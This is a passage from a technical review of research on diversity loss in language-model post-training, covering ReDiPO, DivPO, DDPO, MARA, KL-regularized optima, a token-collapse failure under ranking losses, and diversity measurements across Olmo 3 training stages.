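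None of the ablations leaves out the base model and builds pairs by isolation from the instruct model's samples alone. The rewriting result suggests that base responses contribute a lot, but without that test we can't tell how much of the recovery depends on them. The Qwen results give some reason to doubt their importance, since distinct_10 more than doubled there even though the rewrites often failed to preserve the base response.

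Another set of experiments varied the reward tolerance and the share of pairs kept for each prompt.

| Reward tolerance | Top 10% of pairs | Top 25% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.30 | 6.93 | 7.17 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 7.09 | 7.18 |
| 6 | 7.35 | 7.43 | 7.23 |

All nine settings beat the instruct model's 5.57. With the strictest tolerance and half the pairs, the score was 7.17, so the method doesn't depend on preferring much worse answers. MT-Bench was also slightly higher at that tolerance, between 7.08 and 7.14. The low score in the top left corner may be due more to the amount of training than to the labels, since fewer pairs mean fewer steps in a single pass.

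Samuel and colleagues write that keeping 25% of the pairs consistently gives the best or joint best result, but in their table this holds only at a tolerance of 6. Their headline figure of 7.43 is also the highest of the nine results. The average is 7.08, which would mean recovering 58% of OLMo's lost variety instead of 72%.

### Why DivPO didn't help

DivPO fails here even though it also keeps the DPO loss and changes only the pairs. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample a pool of responses from the model they are training and score them with a reward model. The preferred response is the most diverse one in a band at the top of the reward range, and the rejected response is the least diverse one in a band at the bottom. If the bands have zero width, this is ordinary DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

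The DivPO paper reported large gains in diversity on narrow tasks. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. It named more than 10% of these people Astrid. Among 10,000 outputs, the number of different names, cities and jobs averaged 24% of the number of valid answers. DPO with fresh samples at each step cut this to 9%, while the same setup with DivPO's pairs raised it to 54%.

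In another experiment, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. At a band width of 30%, DivPO produced 75% more unique words than DPO, but its reward was 6% lower. When the original instruct model then wrote paragraphs around those words, the advantage shrank to 15%. Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety by counting words and similar statistics, which can rise even when the ideas stay the same.

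On NoveltyBench, DivPO scored close to ordinary DPO for Qwen and OLMo, and a little below the instruct model for LLaMA. Its design may explain this. DivPO takes the preferred response from the top reward band, so that response always has at least as high a reward as the rejected one. Every DivPO pair with unequal rewards would therefore also be correctly labeled for ordinary DPO. Unlike DivPO, ReDiPO prefers an unusual answer to a typical one that scores slightly higher whenever the gap is within its tolerance.

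The experiment with invented people avoids this problem. Every valid answer had a reward of 1, so the two bands were the same and diversity alone decided the winner in most pairs. That is close to what ReDiPO does, and the gains were large.

The source of the candidates may matter as well. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 98% of its answers. A pool of 16 samples then has a 72% chance of containing only that comparison, which would leave no alternative, such as a loom, for any pair-selection rule to choose. With the 100 samples per prompt that Lanchantin and colleagues used for their story task, the chance falls to 13%.

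The diversity measure may also be part of the problem. In their version of DivPO, Samuel and colleagues treated a response as more diverse if the model gave its tokens a lower average probability, so an ordinary idea in unusual words would score well. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) similarly criticizes other recent training methods as largely lexical. Its alternative changes the objective instead of the pairs, rewarding a group of responses for the volume their embeddings span.

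The comparison uses a single run per model and a reimplementation of DivPO by the developers of a competing method, so it isn't enough to dismiss DivPO. But Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) also found only a small benefit in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*. When they applied DivPO to human-written stories, the model's output was mostly only slightly more varied than with ordinary DPO.

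### DDPO, or weighting each pair by its winner

Chung and colleagues' own method, diversified DPO (DDPO), multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight δ. The weight comes from the average embedding distance between the preferred response and all the other responses to the same prompt. They rescale the weights so that the lowest for each prompt is 0 and the average is 1.

This looks like a change to the objective, but it is equivalent to a change in the data, because giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times. Suppose A beats B in a fraction p of comparisons. The weighted loss is

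−p · δ_A · log σ(z) − (1 − p) · δ_B · log σ(−z)

and at its minimum the odds in favor of A are p/(1 − p) multiplied by δ_A/δ_B. If people prefer A by 60 to 40, and A has a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 1.5, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5. The model then learns that B wins two comparisons out of three. In reward terms, each response gets a bonus of log δ for being unusual. The most typical response to a prompt has a weight of zero, so its wins don't count at all.

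Quality dropped when Chung and colleagues limited the data to four responses per prompt, probably because that zero weight kept one response in four from counting as a winner. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but removed some of the added variety.

They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on stories that Reddit users had posted in response to writing prompts, using upvotes to measure quality. The best DDPO model came close to the variety of the human stories. In a blind comparison of story summaries by five team members, it beat GPT-4o on diversity in every case and on quality by 68% to 24%. It beat ordinary DPO on diversity by 62% to 26%, though the judges agreed very little.

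Ordinary DPO on these stories already gave more varied output than every commercial assistant in the comparison. Chung and colleagues suggest this is because the training data had many different human stories for each prompt. That fits the data view rather well, because the loss was the usual one with β = 0.1, and the model still didn't collapse to the level of an instruct model.

Samuel and colleagues compared DDPO and ReDiPO on Qwen3-4B, with 5,500 prompts from the Reddit data and the same number of training steps.

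| Qwen3-4B | distinct_10 | MT-Bench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.78 | 5.48 | 34.9% | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| Instruct | 2.56 | 7.45 | 81.7% | 28.8% | 4.2% |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 5.29 | 56.6% | 19.8% | 29.6% |
| ReDiPO | 5.88 | 7.38 | 81.7% | 28.7% | 7.5% |

DDPO produced about one more distinct answer in ten, but its scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard were no better than the base model's, and it carried out seven times as many harmful requests as the instruct model. ReDiPO stayed close to the instruct model on everything except HarmBench. It also scored almost as high on variety as it had with the Dolly prompts (6.00), so its gain doesn't depend on those prompts.

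The two methods also differ in training data, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. DDPO learned from human stories on Reddit, while ReDiPO used base and instruct model responses that had passed the safety and quality filters. Either the weighting or the source of the text could explain the loss of assistant behavior, and the source probably matters more.

### What an isolation score can miss

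In ReDiPO's pairs, an embedding model determined which response was more isolated and a reward model determined which responses were good enough, without any human comparisons. Embeddings mix wording, tone and topic, so an isolated response may contain a new idea or just an odd treatment of an old one.

For the monster prompt, Samuel and colleagues count ten distinct archetypes among the ReDiPO model's ten monsters, including a stone spider and a child's lost pet that turned to stone. This is a real improvement on the instruct model, which gave ten child spirits. But half of the new monsters are still translucent or semi-transparent, and three have backstories about a child named Elara, a name that also appears twice in the instruct model's answers. The base model's monsters included a giant serpent, an undead mage and golems built by an underground society.

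*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* describes this kind of hidden repetition in creative writing. Even after diversity-preserving training, models kept reusing the same emotional arcs and types of opening, which the usual word-based and embedding-based measures don't detect. The ReDiPO evaluation doesn't test for either pattern, and its only measure of diversity is distinct_10.

The gains aren't circular, because distinct_10 doesn't use the embedding score that made the labels. The accuracy of its classifier is uncertain, though, because Zhang and colleagues give 79% in their main text but 71% in an appendix. Vinay Samuel, ReDiPO's lead author, also worked on NoveltyBench's code.

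All three models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the team trained only adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the frozen model. Larger models tend to produce less varied output. On NoveltyBench, Google's Gemma 2 scores 5.66 with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. ReDiPO recovered 55% of the lost variety in the most collapsed of the three small models, but it might recover less in a large one. Training all the weights could help, but it could also bring the model closer to the lopsided optimum that the labels define.

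Factual questions are another risk. The training prompts include open questions, and some presumably have one right answer. If two responses to such a question disagree, the labels favor the more unusual one, and only the reward model can keep a wrong answer from being preferred. Samuel and colleagues warn against using ReDiPO for factual tasks, and none of their benchmarks measures factual accuracy directly.

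Human labels on ReDiPO's pairs would help test for typicality bias. The responses in each pair have similar rewards but differ in how unusual they are, which is close to the controlled comparison that the HelpSteer estimate of the bias lacked. If annotators chose the more typical response well over half the time, that would be better evidence of the bias than any likelihood regression. If they split evenly, ReDiPO's labels would be adding a preference for unusual responses that people don't have.

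## Narrow training targets and unstable training under unchanged labels

ReDiPO worked partly because its training stopped long before the model reached the distribution that the labels define. That distribution is the training target, and it can be narrow even when every label is correct. Training can also fail to reach its target and damage the model in the process.

### A target with one dominant answer

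*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model would behave if developers optimized the usual objective perfectly. It covers preference rewards and tasks with checkable answers, where a program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. In the closed-form optimum, the odds between answers a and b are the reference odds multiplied by exp((r_a − r_b)/β), and either factor can make one answer dominate.

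The reward gap matters most when β is small. Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, a gap that a reward model could easily produce by mistake. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning tasks, no KL term at all.

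Answers with equal rewards keep the reference model's proportions, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this includes its imbalances. Suppose the reference model solves a geometry problem by synthetic geometry in 15% of attempts and by coordinates in 1%, and gets it wrong in the other 84%. With a reward of 1 for either correct method, 0 for wrong answers and β = 0.1, the optimum is 93.7% synthetic solutions, 6.2% coordinate solutions and 0.02% wrong answers. Synthetic solutions are still 15 times as common as coordinate solutions, and lowering β further doesn't change that ratio.

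Whether to call this collapse is debatable. The coordinate method went from 1% to 6% of solutions, so the chance of seeing it in ten samples rose from 10% to 48%. Training removed the errors but did not change the preference between correct methods. The result is narrow only compared with a target that gives both methods equal probability.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, which one is more common after training can depend on β. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the likelier of two good answers a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. Their log probabilities under the reference model were −4.05 and −5.95. The two answers should be equally common at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the trained distribution did switch from the likelier answer to the rarer one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Balancing a pair with different rewards or reference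 probabilities would generally require a different β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that KL regularization prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability whenever the reference model does. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will effectively never be sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to have a high probability, which is closer to what users would notice.

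### Forward instead of reverse KL

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the trained model's outputs, while forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's outputs. Forward KL becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to something the reference model produces, so it has a reputation for preserving variety. Reverse KL has a reputation for settling on one peak of the reference distribution.

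Reverse KL's reputation for settling on one mode comes from fitting simple models. Fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks by minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a model flexible enough to represent both peaks can reach the same distribution with either divergence, and a language model is far more flexible than a bell curve.

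Using forward KL as the penalty is a different matter, because it changes the target. The optimum becomes

π_opt(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. The reward now acts through a fraction instead of an exponential, which is gentler. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer B if the reference model finds A and B equally likely and B's reward is 0.1 lower.

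| β | Share of B, reverse KL | Share of B, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴² % | 0.5% |

Forward KL therefore keeps a slightly worse answer from vanishing, though B is still rare at small β. It doesn't change the balance between tied answers, because equal rewards give them the same fraction and they again keep their reference proportions. In the geometry example at β = 0.1, forward KL gives 86% synthetic solutions, 5.7% coordinate solutions and 8.3% wrong answers. The ratio of synthetic to coordinate solutions is still 15 to 1, and wrong answers are hundreds of times more common than under reverse KL.

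*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to reverse KL, which it says reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds. Its method, DMPO, builds a target distribution from a group of sampled answers and approximates the forward KL towards that target. This differs from adding a forward KL penalty towards the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the penalized objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the direction of the KL may well affect what happens during training, while the result of GX-Chen and colleagues is about where perfect training ends. If the target is lopsided, a method that matches it faithfully will produce a lopsided model, whichever direction of KL it uses.

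### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by editing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers it picks an anchor z, the one with the highest probability under the reference model. The new reward is

r(y) if r(y) < τ

r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)] if r(y) ≥ τ

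The bonus for a rare answer exactly offsets its low reference probability. In the geometry example, the anchor is the synthetic solution, and the coordinate solution is 15 times rarer under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the coordinate solution's reward therefore rises by 0.1 × log 15, or 0.27. The formula for the optimum divides this bonus by β and exponentiates it, which gives a factor of 15.

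| Geometry example | Synthetic | Coordinates | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 15% | 1% | 84% |
| Original rewards | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary optimum, β = 0.1 | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.02% |
| MARA rewards | 1 | 1.27 | 0 |
| MARA optimum, β = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.01% |

The reward formula works for reverse KL but overshoots under forward KL, where the same edited rewards give an optimum with 88% coordinate solutions and 5.5% synthetic ones. GX-Chen and colleagues also give a second version of MARA that replaces each good answer's reference probability with the anchor's instead of adding a bonus. The two versions are equivalent under reverse KL, but only the second gives the methods equal shares under forward KL (46% each, with 8% wrong). In their simulations, MARA produced equal shares under both penalties.

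MARA ignores differences among answers whose reward is at least τ. With τ = 0.9, an answer with a reward of 0.9 ends up as common as one with a reward of 1. That suits writing metaphors, where a small difference in reward is mostly noise, but a developer has to choose τ. For open-ended tasks, GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch.

Like preference matching, MARA works on strings, so a method that can be worded many ways still ends up more common than a method with only one wording. Above the threshold, the reference model also no longer keeps strange text unlikely. If a grader checks only the final number, MARA's target would make the right number surrounded by nonsense as likely as a clean solution. In practice, only answers that the model has sampled get the bonus, which limits this problem but also means that MARA can't restore an answer that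 the model never samples.

### Tests on language models and molecules

In the simplest language-model test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. They repeated this with several values of β and random seeds. With the ordinary objective, every run but one ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers nearly equally often, and they learned the required format just as well.

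In the second test, which is closer to ordinary use, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on real chat requests with a reward model and evaluated on NoveltyBench's curated prompts. A reward model not used in training scored quality. GRPO and RLOO, in the table, are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model | Quality score | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
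| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored higher on quality than the other trained models, and its forward KL version gave the most distinct answers. The standard errors were about 0.1 for quality and 0.25 for distinct answers, so the reverse KL version, which the theory mainly addresses, was indistinguishable from the baselines on distinct answers. None of the trained models matched the starting model's embedding diversity. The test had little collapse to repair, since ordinary RLOO reduced distinct answers only from 4.01 to 3.88.

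The third test used chemical language models, which write molecules as text. Developers want to find many different promising molecules with a limited number of evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm for this, and ran each version with five seeds on two drug-design tasks. Yield is the number of unique molecules whose reward exceeds a cutoff.

| Task and cutoff | REINVENT yield | MARA yield | Structural clusters, REINVENT and MARA |
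|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 67 and 59 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 and 6 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 and 36 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 8 and 8 |

MARA found 4% to 12% more good molecules, although variation between seeds could account for some of the gains. At the stricter cutoff, it also needed about 10% fewer evaluations to reach a fixed number of good molecules. The number of structural clusters, which measures how many broadly different kinds of molecule were found, didn't increase. This makes sense because MARA spreads probability over strings, and many different strings can describe closely related molecules.

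### Is MARA a data fix or an objective fix?

MARA changes only the reward for each response and leaves the KL term and β alone, so in that sense it is a data fix. Its reward is a special case of the one that steers ordinary training to any chosen target. Here, the target divides probability equally among the good answers. In terms of typicality bias, MARA sets α to −β for answers above the threshold and to zero for the rest, so it overcorrects in the same direction as ReDiPO's labels but by a calculated amount.

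A developer could turn the edited rewards into preference labels for standard DPO. In the geometry example, the coordinate solution would have to win 56.7% of its comparisons with the synthetic one. Against a wrong answer, the coordinate solution would have to win 78.1% of the time and the synthetic one 73.1%. GX-Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning throughout and didn't train on such pairs, so this remains a calculation.

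On the other reading, the edit has nothing to do with data. No annotator thinks that a coordinate solution is worth 0.27 more than a synthetic one. The bonus comes from β and the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues themselves show that their method produces the same gradient as an altered KL penalty. For a good answer, the training signal becomes

r(z) − β · log[π(y)/π_ref(z)]

Since π_ref(z) is the same for every good answer, the penalty no longer depends on how likely y is under the reference model. In Soft Preference Learning's terms, the entropy weight stays at β and the cross-entropy weight falls to zero, but only for good answers. *SAGE*, a method for training reasoning models, makes the same kind of change explicitly by reshaping the distribution that the KL term anchors the model to.

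The second reading describes the method better, because the training algorithm chooses a new anchor from each batch of the model's own samples, and no fixed dataset could record that. The first reading is more useful for anyone who wants to keep standard DPO, but a small β makes it hard to apply. At β = 0.001, the bonus for the coordinate solution is only 0.0027, far smaller than the error of any reward model.

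### Feedback during training

The narrow target can't explain one result of the integer experiment. When 1 and 2 earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the starting model's proportions of the two. Unless that model almost always answered 1, the runs that gave one answer every time overshot their target. GX-Chen and colleagues write that most of the collapsed runs chose 1, which suggests that a few chose 2, and no value of β makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one.

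Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the training process. They treat each outcome as a single choice, follow the gradient of the expected reward in idealized continuous training, and find that

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j

Here p is an outcome's current probability and A is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's average reward. Two equally good answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets a bigger update because its advantage is multiplied by its higher probability, so it becomes even more common.

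The effect is real, but Sinha and colleagues understate its limits. If all answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. While some wrong answers remain, the drift continues, but it weakens as they disappear. Suppose two correct answers start at 50% and 30%, and wrong answers make up the other 20%. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the ratio between the two correct answers has grown from 1.7 to about 3.7, a noticeable loss of variety but far from total collapse.

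They also claim that the equation holds with or without a KL penalty, but it describes only the reward part of the gradient. With the penalty, the objective has a single optimum, where the two answers have their reference proportions, and the penalty pulls them back when they drift from those proportions. At β = 0.001 that pull is weak, and sampling noise adds drift, so a real run could easily end up at one answer.

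Their remedy is to divide each answer's reward by the fraction of the current group of samples that contains it. If 12 of 16 samples use the synthetic method and 4 use coordinates, rewards of 1 become 1.33 and 4. In the idealized setting, this makes each answer's probability proportional to its original reward. On a grid task with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO and another method, FlowRL, each settled on one region, while the corrected GRPO found all four. The correction reduced the distance from the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in a larger, four-dimensional version of the task.

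MARA also rewards rarity, but measures it against the fixed reference model instead of the changing policy. The method of Sinha and colleagues needs a rule for when two responses count as the same outcome, which is easy to define for a final number but hard for a story.

### A hidden shift that ranking losses barely penalize

A model can also break down in a way largely unrelated to which good answers it prefers. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank responses. The model soon did little except repeat the token "textt", but it still put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists.

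Their data were 5,383 lists for a driving assistant, each with four responses ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. The loss, which uses no reference model, trains the model to give each response a higher average log probability per token than all the worse ones. At each position in the rejected responses, the team compared the trained model's token probabilities with the base model's. After 504 steps, 89% of the probability that training had taken from other tokens had gone to "textt", which the base model almost never used.

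The team repeated the experiment on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original training budget. Twelve of these settled on a single token, and the other two mostly cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B was the clearest exception. Its samples stayed almost as fluent as the base model's even at six times the budget. Llama-2 collapsed in the same way when the team trained all its weights instead of an adapter. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf".

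To explain this, Li and colleagues compared the models' final hidden states, the vectors from which the output layer calculates a score for every token. They subtracted the base model's vector from the trained model's at each position and averaged the differences. The shift was nearly the same at every position, for every prompt and for both chosen and rejected responses. The cosine similarity between the shifts for chosen and rejected responses was between 0.83 and 0.996.

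A ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores. In four collapsed runs, the shift alone lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats, so the loss did almost nothing to correct it. The output layer turns the same shift into a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. Whatever the prompt, a token ranks first at any position where its bonus is larger than the lead of the base model's top token. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the bonus to the lead the dose. Across 510 training snapshots, no token took over most positions while the median dose was below 1.

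Their interventions suggest that the shift helped cause the collapse. Adding it to an untreated base model recreated the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on token scores from a collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. The repaired model wrote normal text but had never learned the answer format, a failure the shift had hidden.

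### The same pairs under different losses

Li and colleagues found the shift under every loss they tested, but its effects depended on how strong the loss's gradient remained. A ranking loss's gradient shrinks as the scores of the two responses move apart, and the team calculated the per-token gap at which it falls to about 1% of its initial value. With per-token averaging at their setting of β = 0.12, the gap is 42 nats. Standard DPO sums log probabilities over the whole response, about 182 tokens on average, so at β = 0.1 the gap is only 0.3 nats per token. SimPO, which averages per token and uses no reference model, is in between.

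The runs in the table all train on the same UltraFeedback pairs. A budget of 3× means three times the usual training. The last column gives the share of 300 unseen prompts on which a public reward model scored the run's answer higher than its starting model's. All the runs use Llama-2-7B except the two that start from a fine-tuned checkpoint, which use Llama-3-8B.

| Loss and budget | Gap per token (nats) | Dose | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Preferred to starting model |
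|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model, 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained, 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO from a fine-tuned checkpoint, 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO from a fine-tuned checkpoint, 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| Standard DPO, 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
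| Standard DPO, 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Trained on the same pairs, DPO produced a usable model, while a per-token loss produced one that repeats a token forever. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't help, so the reference model can't be what keeps DPO stable. Li and colleagues attribute its stability to the small gap per token.

Training SimPO from the base model causes a second kind of damage. The samples rarely repeat, but they become strings of unrelated words, and the reward model scores the base model's answers higher more than nine times out of ten. Adding the shift alone to the base model doesn't reproduce this, so it must have another cause. Starting from a fine-tuned checkpoint, as developers normally do, made SimPO much safer at the usual amount of training, though further training still lowered quality.

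Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, those that ranked unseen responses more accurately tended to write answers that scored lower on the reward model (a rank correlation of −0.78). A developer who watches only ranking accuracy would therefore keep training. In seven of nine lineages, the token that eventually took over was already among the eight that the shift favored most, up to 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this in completed runs and haven't yet used it to stop a run before the takeover.

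### What penalizing the shift prevents

The proposed fix changes the loss in three ways. It subtracts the average shift from the hidden states before scoring rejected responses, so that a larger shift no longer lowers their scores. It also penalizes the length of the shift, its largest effects on individual tokens, or both. In the driving experiments, the team added a supervised term that trains the model directly on the best response in each list, and they used the same term in the comparison runs.

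With this recipe, none of four base models collapsed onto a single token, even though each was at or beyond the budget at which it had collapsed without the recipe. No token received more than 20% of the displaced probability, and the one that received the most was always an ordinary token such as a period. Three Llama-2 runs that used other safeguards but did not control the shift left 71% to 81% on one rare token. Ranking accuracy stayed within about two points of the runs without the penalties.

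The benefit is harder to see in the generated text. The Llama-2 run with only the supervised term had 71% of the displaced probability on one token, but only 2% of its samples were degenerate, compared with 6% to 12% for the full recipe. Li and colleagues found that the supervised term can move the problem to positions after the end of the answer, where normal sampling doesn't reach it. On UltraFeedback, the recipe's answers scored higher than the base model's under the reward model on 65% of prompts, compared with 64% for the supervised term alone and 66% to 68% for standard DPO. Subtracting the shift and penalizing its token effects without the supervised term gave only 17%. So the penalties keep one token from taking over where sampling doesn't show it, but most of the quality seems to come from the supervised term.

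At six times the budget, the recipe was no longer enough. In OLMo models, about half of the displaced probability went to punctuation and early endings. Adding a penalty on the part of the change that differs between positions fixed OLMo-3 but made OLMo-2 loop through related words. The team calibrated the penalty strengths on the driving data and ran most settings only once.

New labels would probably not prevent this failure. The shift is common to both responses in a pair, so swapping which one is preferred wouldn't make the loss more sensitive to it. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that purely supervised training on the driving data produced a similar, milder shift without any preference labels. The token that took over varied with the dataset.

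### Broken vocabulary and missing answers

A model that compares time to a river every time still answers well, unlike a model that has lost the ability to answer and repeats "textt". The *ECHO* experiments measure repetition, fluency and reward-model preference, none of which would detect a loss of valid alternatives. Standard DPO passed all three tests on Llama-2, but the same training loss made a LLaMA instruct model's answers less varied in Samuel and colleagues' control run.

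The two failures can also distort diversity scores in opposite directions. A single repeated token looks like extreme mode collapse, but it comes from a fault in the hidden states that redistributing probability among good answers would not fix. SimPO's strings of unrelated words would score as highly diverse on embedding distance, and a classifier that counts functionally different answers might well count each string as new.

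ReDiPO is unlikely to suffer from the hidden shift. By Li and colleagues' calculation, its lower β of 0.03 and 182-token responses give a gap of 0.9 nats per token, well below SimPO's 2.4. Its training is also short. The risk is greater if a developer uses the same diverse pairs with a loss that averages over tokens, or trains much longer to try to recover more answers.

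## Olmo 3: the same training stages with different data

ReDiPO, MARA and the other remedies each change a single training run. A developer's pipeline has several runs in sequence, and each starts with the variety that remains after the previous one. Olmo 3's public checkpoints let researchers measure variety throughout the pipeline and compare pipelines that use the same methods on different data.

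Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, from three lineages that share one base model. The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, mathematics, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people disagree. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt, removed any reasoning text and computed the mean embedding distance between the final answers.

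| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Base model | Think, after its supervised stage | Base model |
| Supervised data | 2.3 million reasoning examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources including three GPT models | None |
| Preference data (DPO) | 200,000 pairs | 260,000 pairs from the same pool of prompts, plus multi-turn and GPT-judged pairs | None |
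| Reinforcement learning | Checkable rewards, no KL penalty | Same as Think | Same type, with separate versions for math, code, instruction following and general tasks |

### Where each lineage lost variety

The next table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
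|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's diversity loss happened before preference training began. Karouzos and colleagues suggest this is because two related teacher models wrote all its supervised examples. Instruct lost less than Think at the supervised stage and much more during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the same training method can have quite different effects depending on the data used in earlier stages.

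The Instruct row doesn't show that the Instruct model started from the Think checkpoint, which had already fallen from 100% to 38%. Its own supervised data then brought it back up to 62%. The successive changes in the Instruct lineage were therefore −62, +24, −23 and −5 points. The 24-point gain is the most interesting result in the study for the data explanation, because further supervised training on broader data undid part of the drop from narrower data without a change in the loss function.

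The gain varied by task. Based on the paper's per-task scores, Instruct's supervised stage recovered 89% of the diversity that Think had lost on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 53% on news summaries from the XSum dataset. It recovered only 12% on story writing, and diversity fell further on WildBench, a collection of real chat requests.

Some of the regained variety also came from poor outputs. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a language model judge preferred the Instruct checkpoint's summaries to the human-written ones 20% of the time after the supervised stage, compared with 48% for the base model. DPO raised this to 95% and cut diversity by two thirds. Much of the diversity lost in DPO may therefore have come from poor summaries. On TruthfulQA, however, DPO halved diversity without improving accuracy.

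On the four most open-ended tasks (general instructions, stories, contested questions and chat requests), where people worry about mode collapse, both lineages lost most of their diversity before DPO. Think had lost 60% by the end of its supervised stages and Instruct had lost 56%. DPO then removed another 5 points from Think and 10 from Instruct. So the contrast between a lineage that collapses early and one that collapses during DPO comes mostly from summaries, math and code.

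Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think lost little diversity during DPO because the model had already collapsed, so the preferred and rejected responses were both close to its usual answer and left DPO little to change. I don't think this explanation works for DPO on a fixed dataset.

The preference pairs don't come from the model being trained, and at the first step the DPO loss pushes equally hard on every pair, however varied the model's outputs are. Think had less diversity to lose than Instruct, but that doesn't fully explain its smaller drop, because DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity and more than a third of Instruct's.

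The team also tested whether reasoning before answering makes answers less diverse. They made the Think models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. Diversity stayed the same on average for most tasks, as the abstract states, but it increased for summaries. The mean embedding distance doubled on Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, and rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN articles. Judges liked these summaries far less, so the extra diversity probably came from failed attempts. On stories, the distance rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, compared with 0.540 for the base model.

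### Removed errors and lost answers

Six of the tasks have checkable answers, so Karouzos and colleagues could separate the removal of errors from the loss of correct answers. On GSM8K, the distance falls from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model for all answers, and from 0.135 to 0.050 for correct ones. The drop is 0.121 for all answers and 0.085 for correct ones, so about 70% of it reflects lost variety among correct answers.

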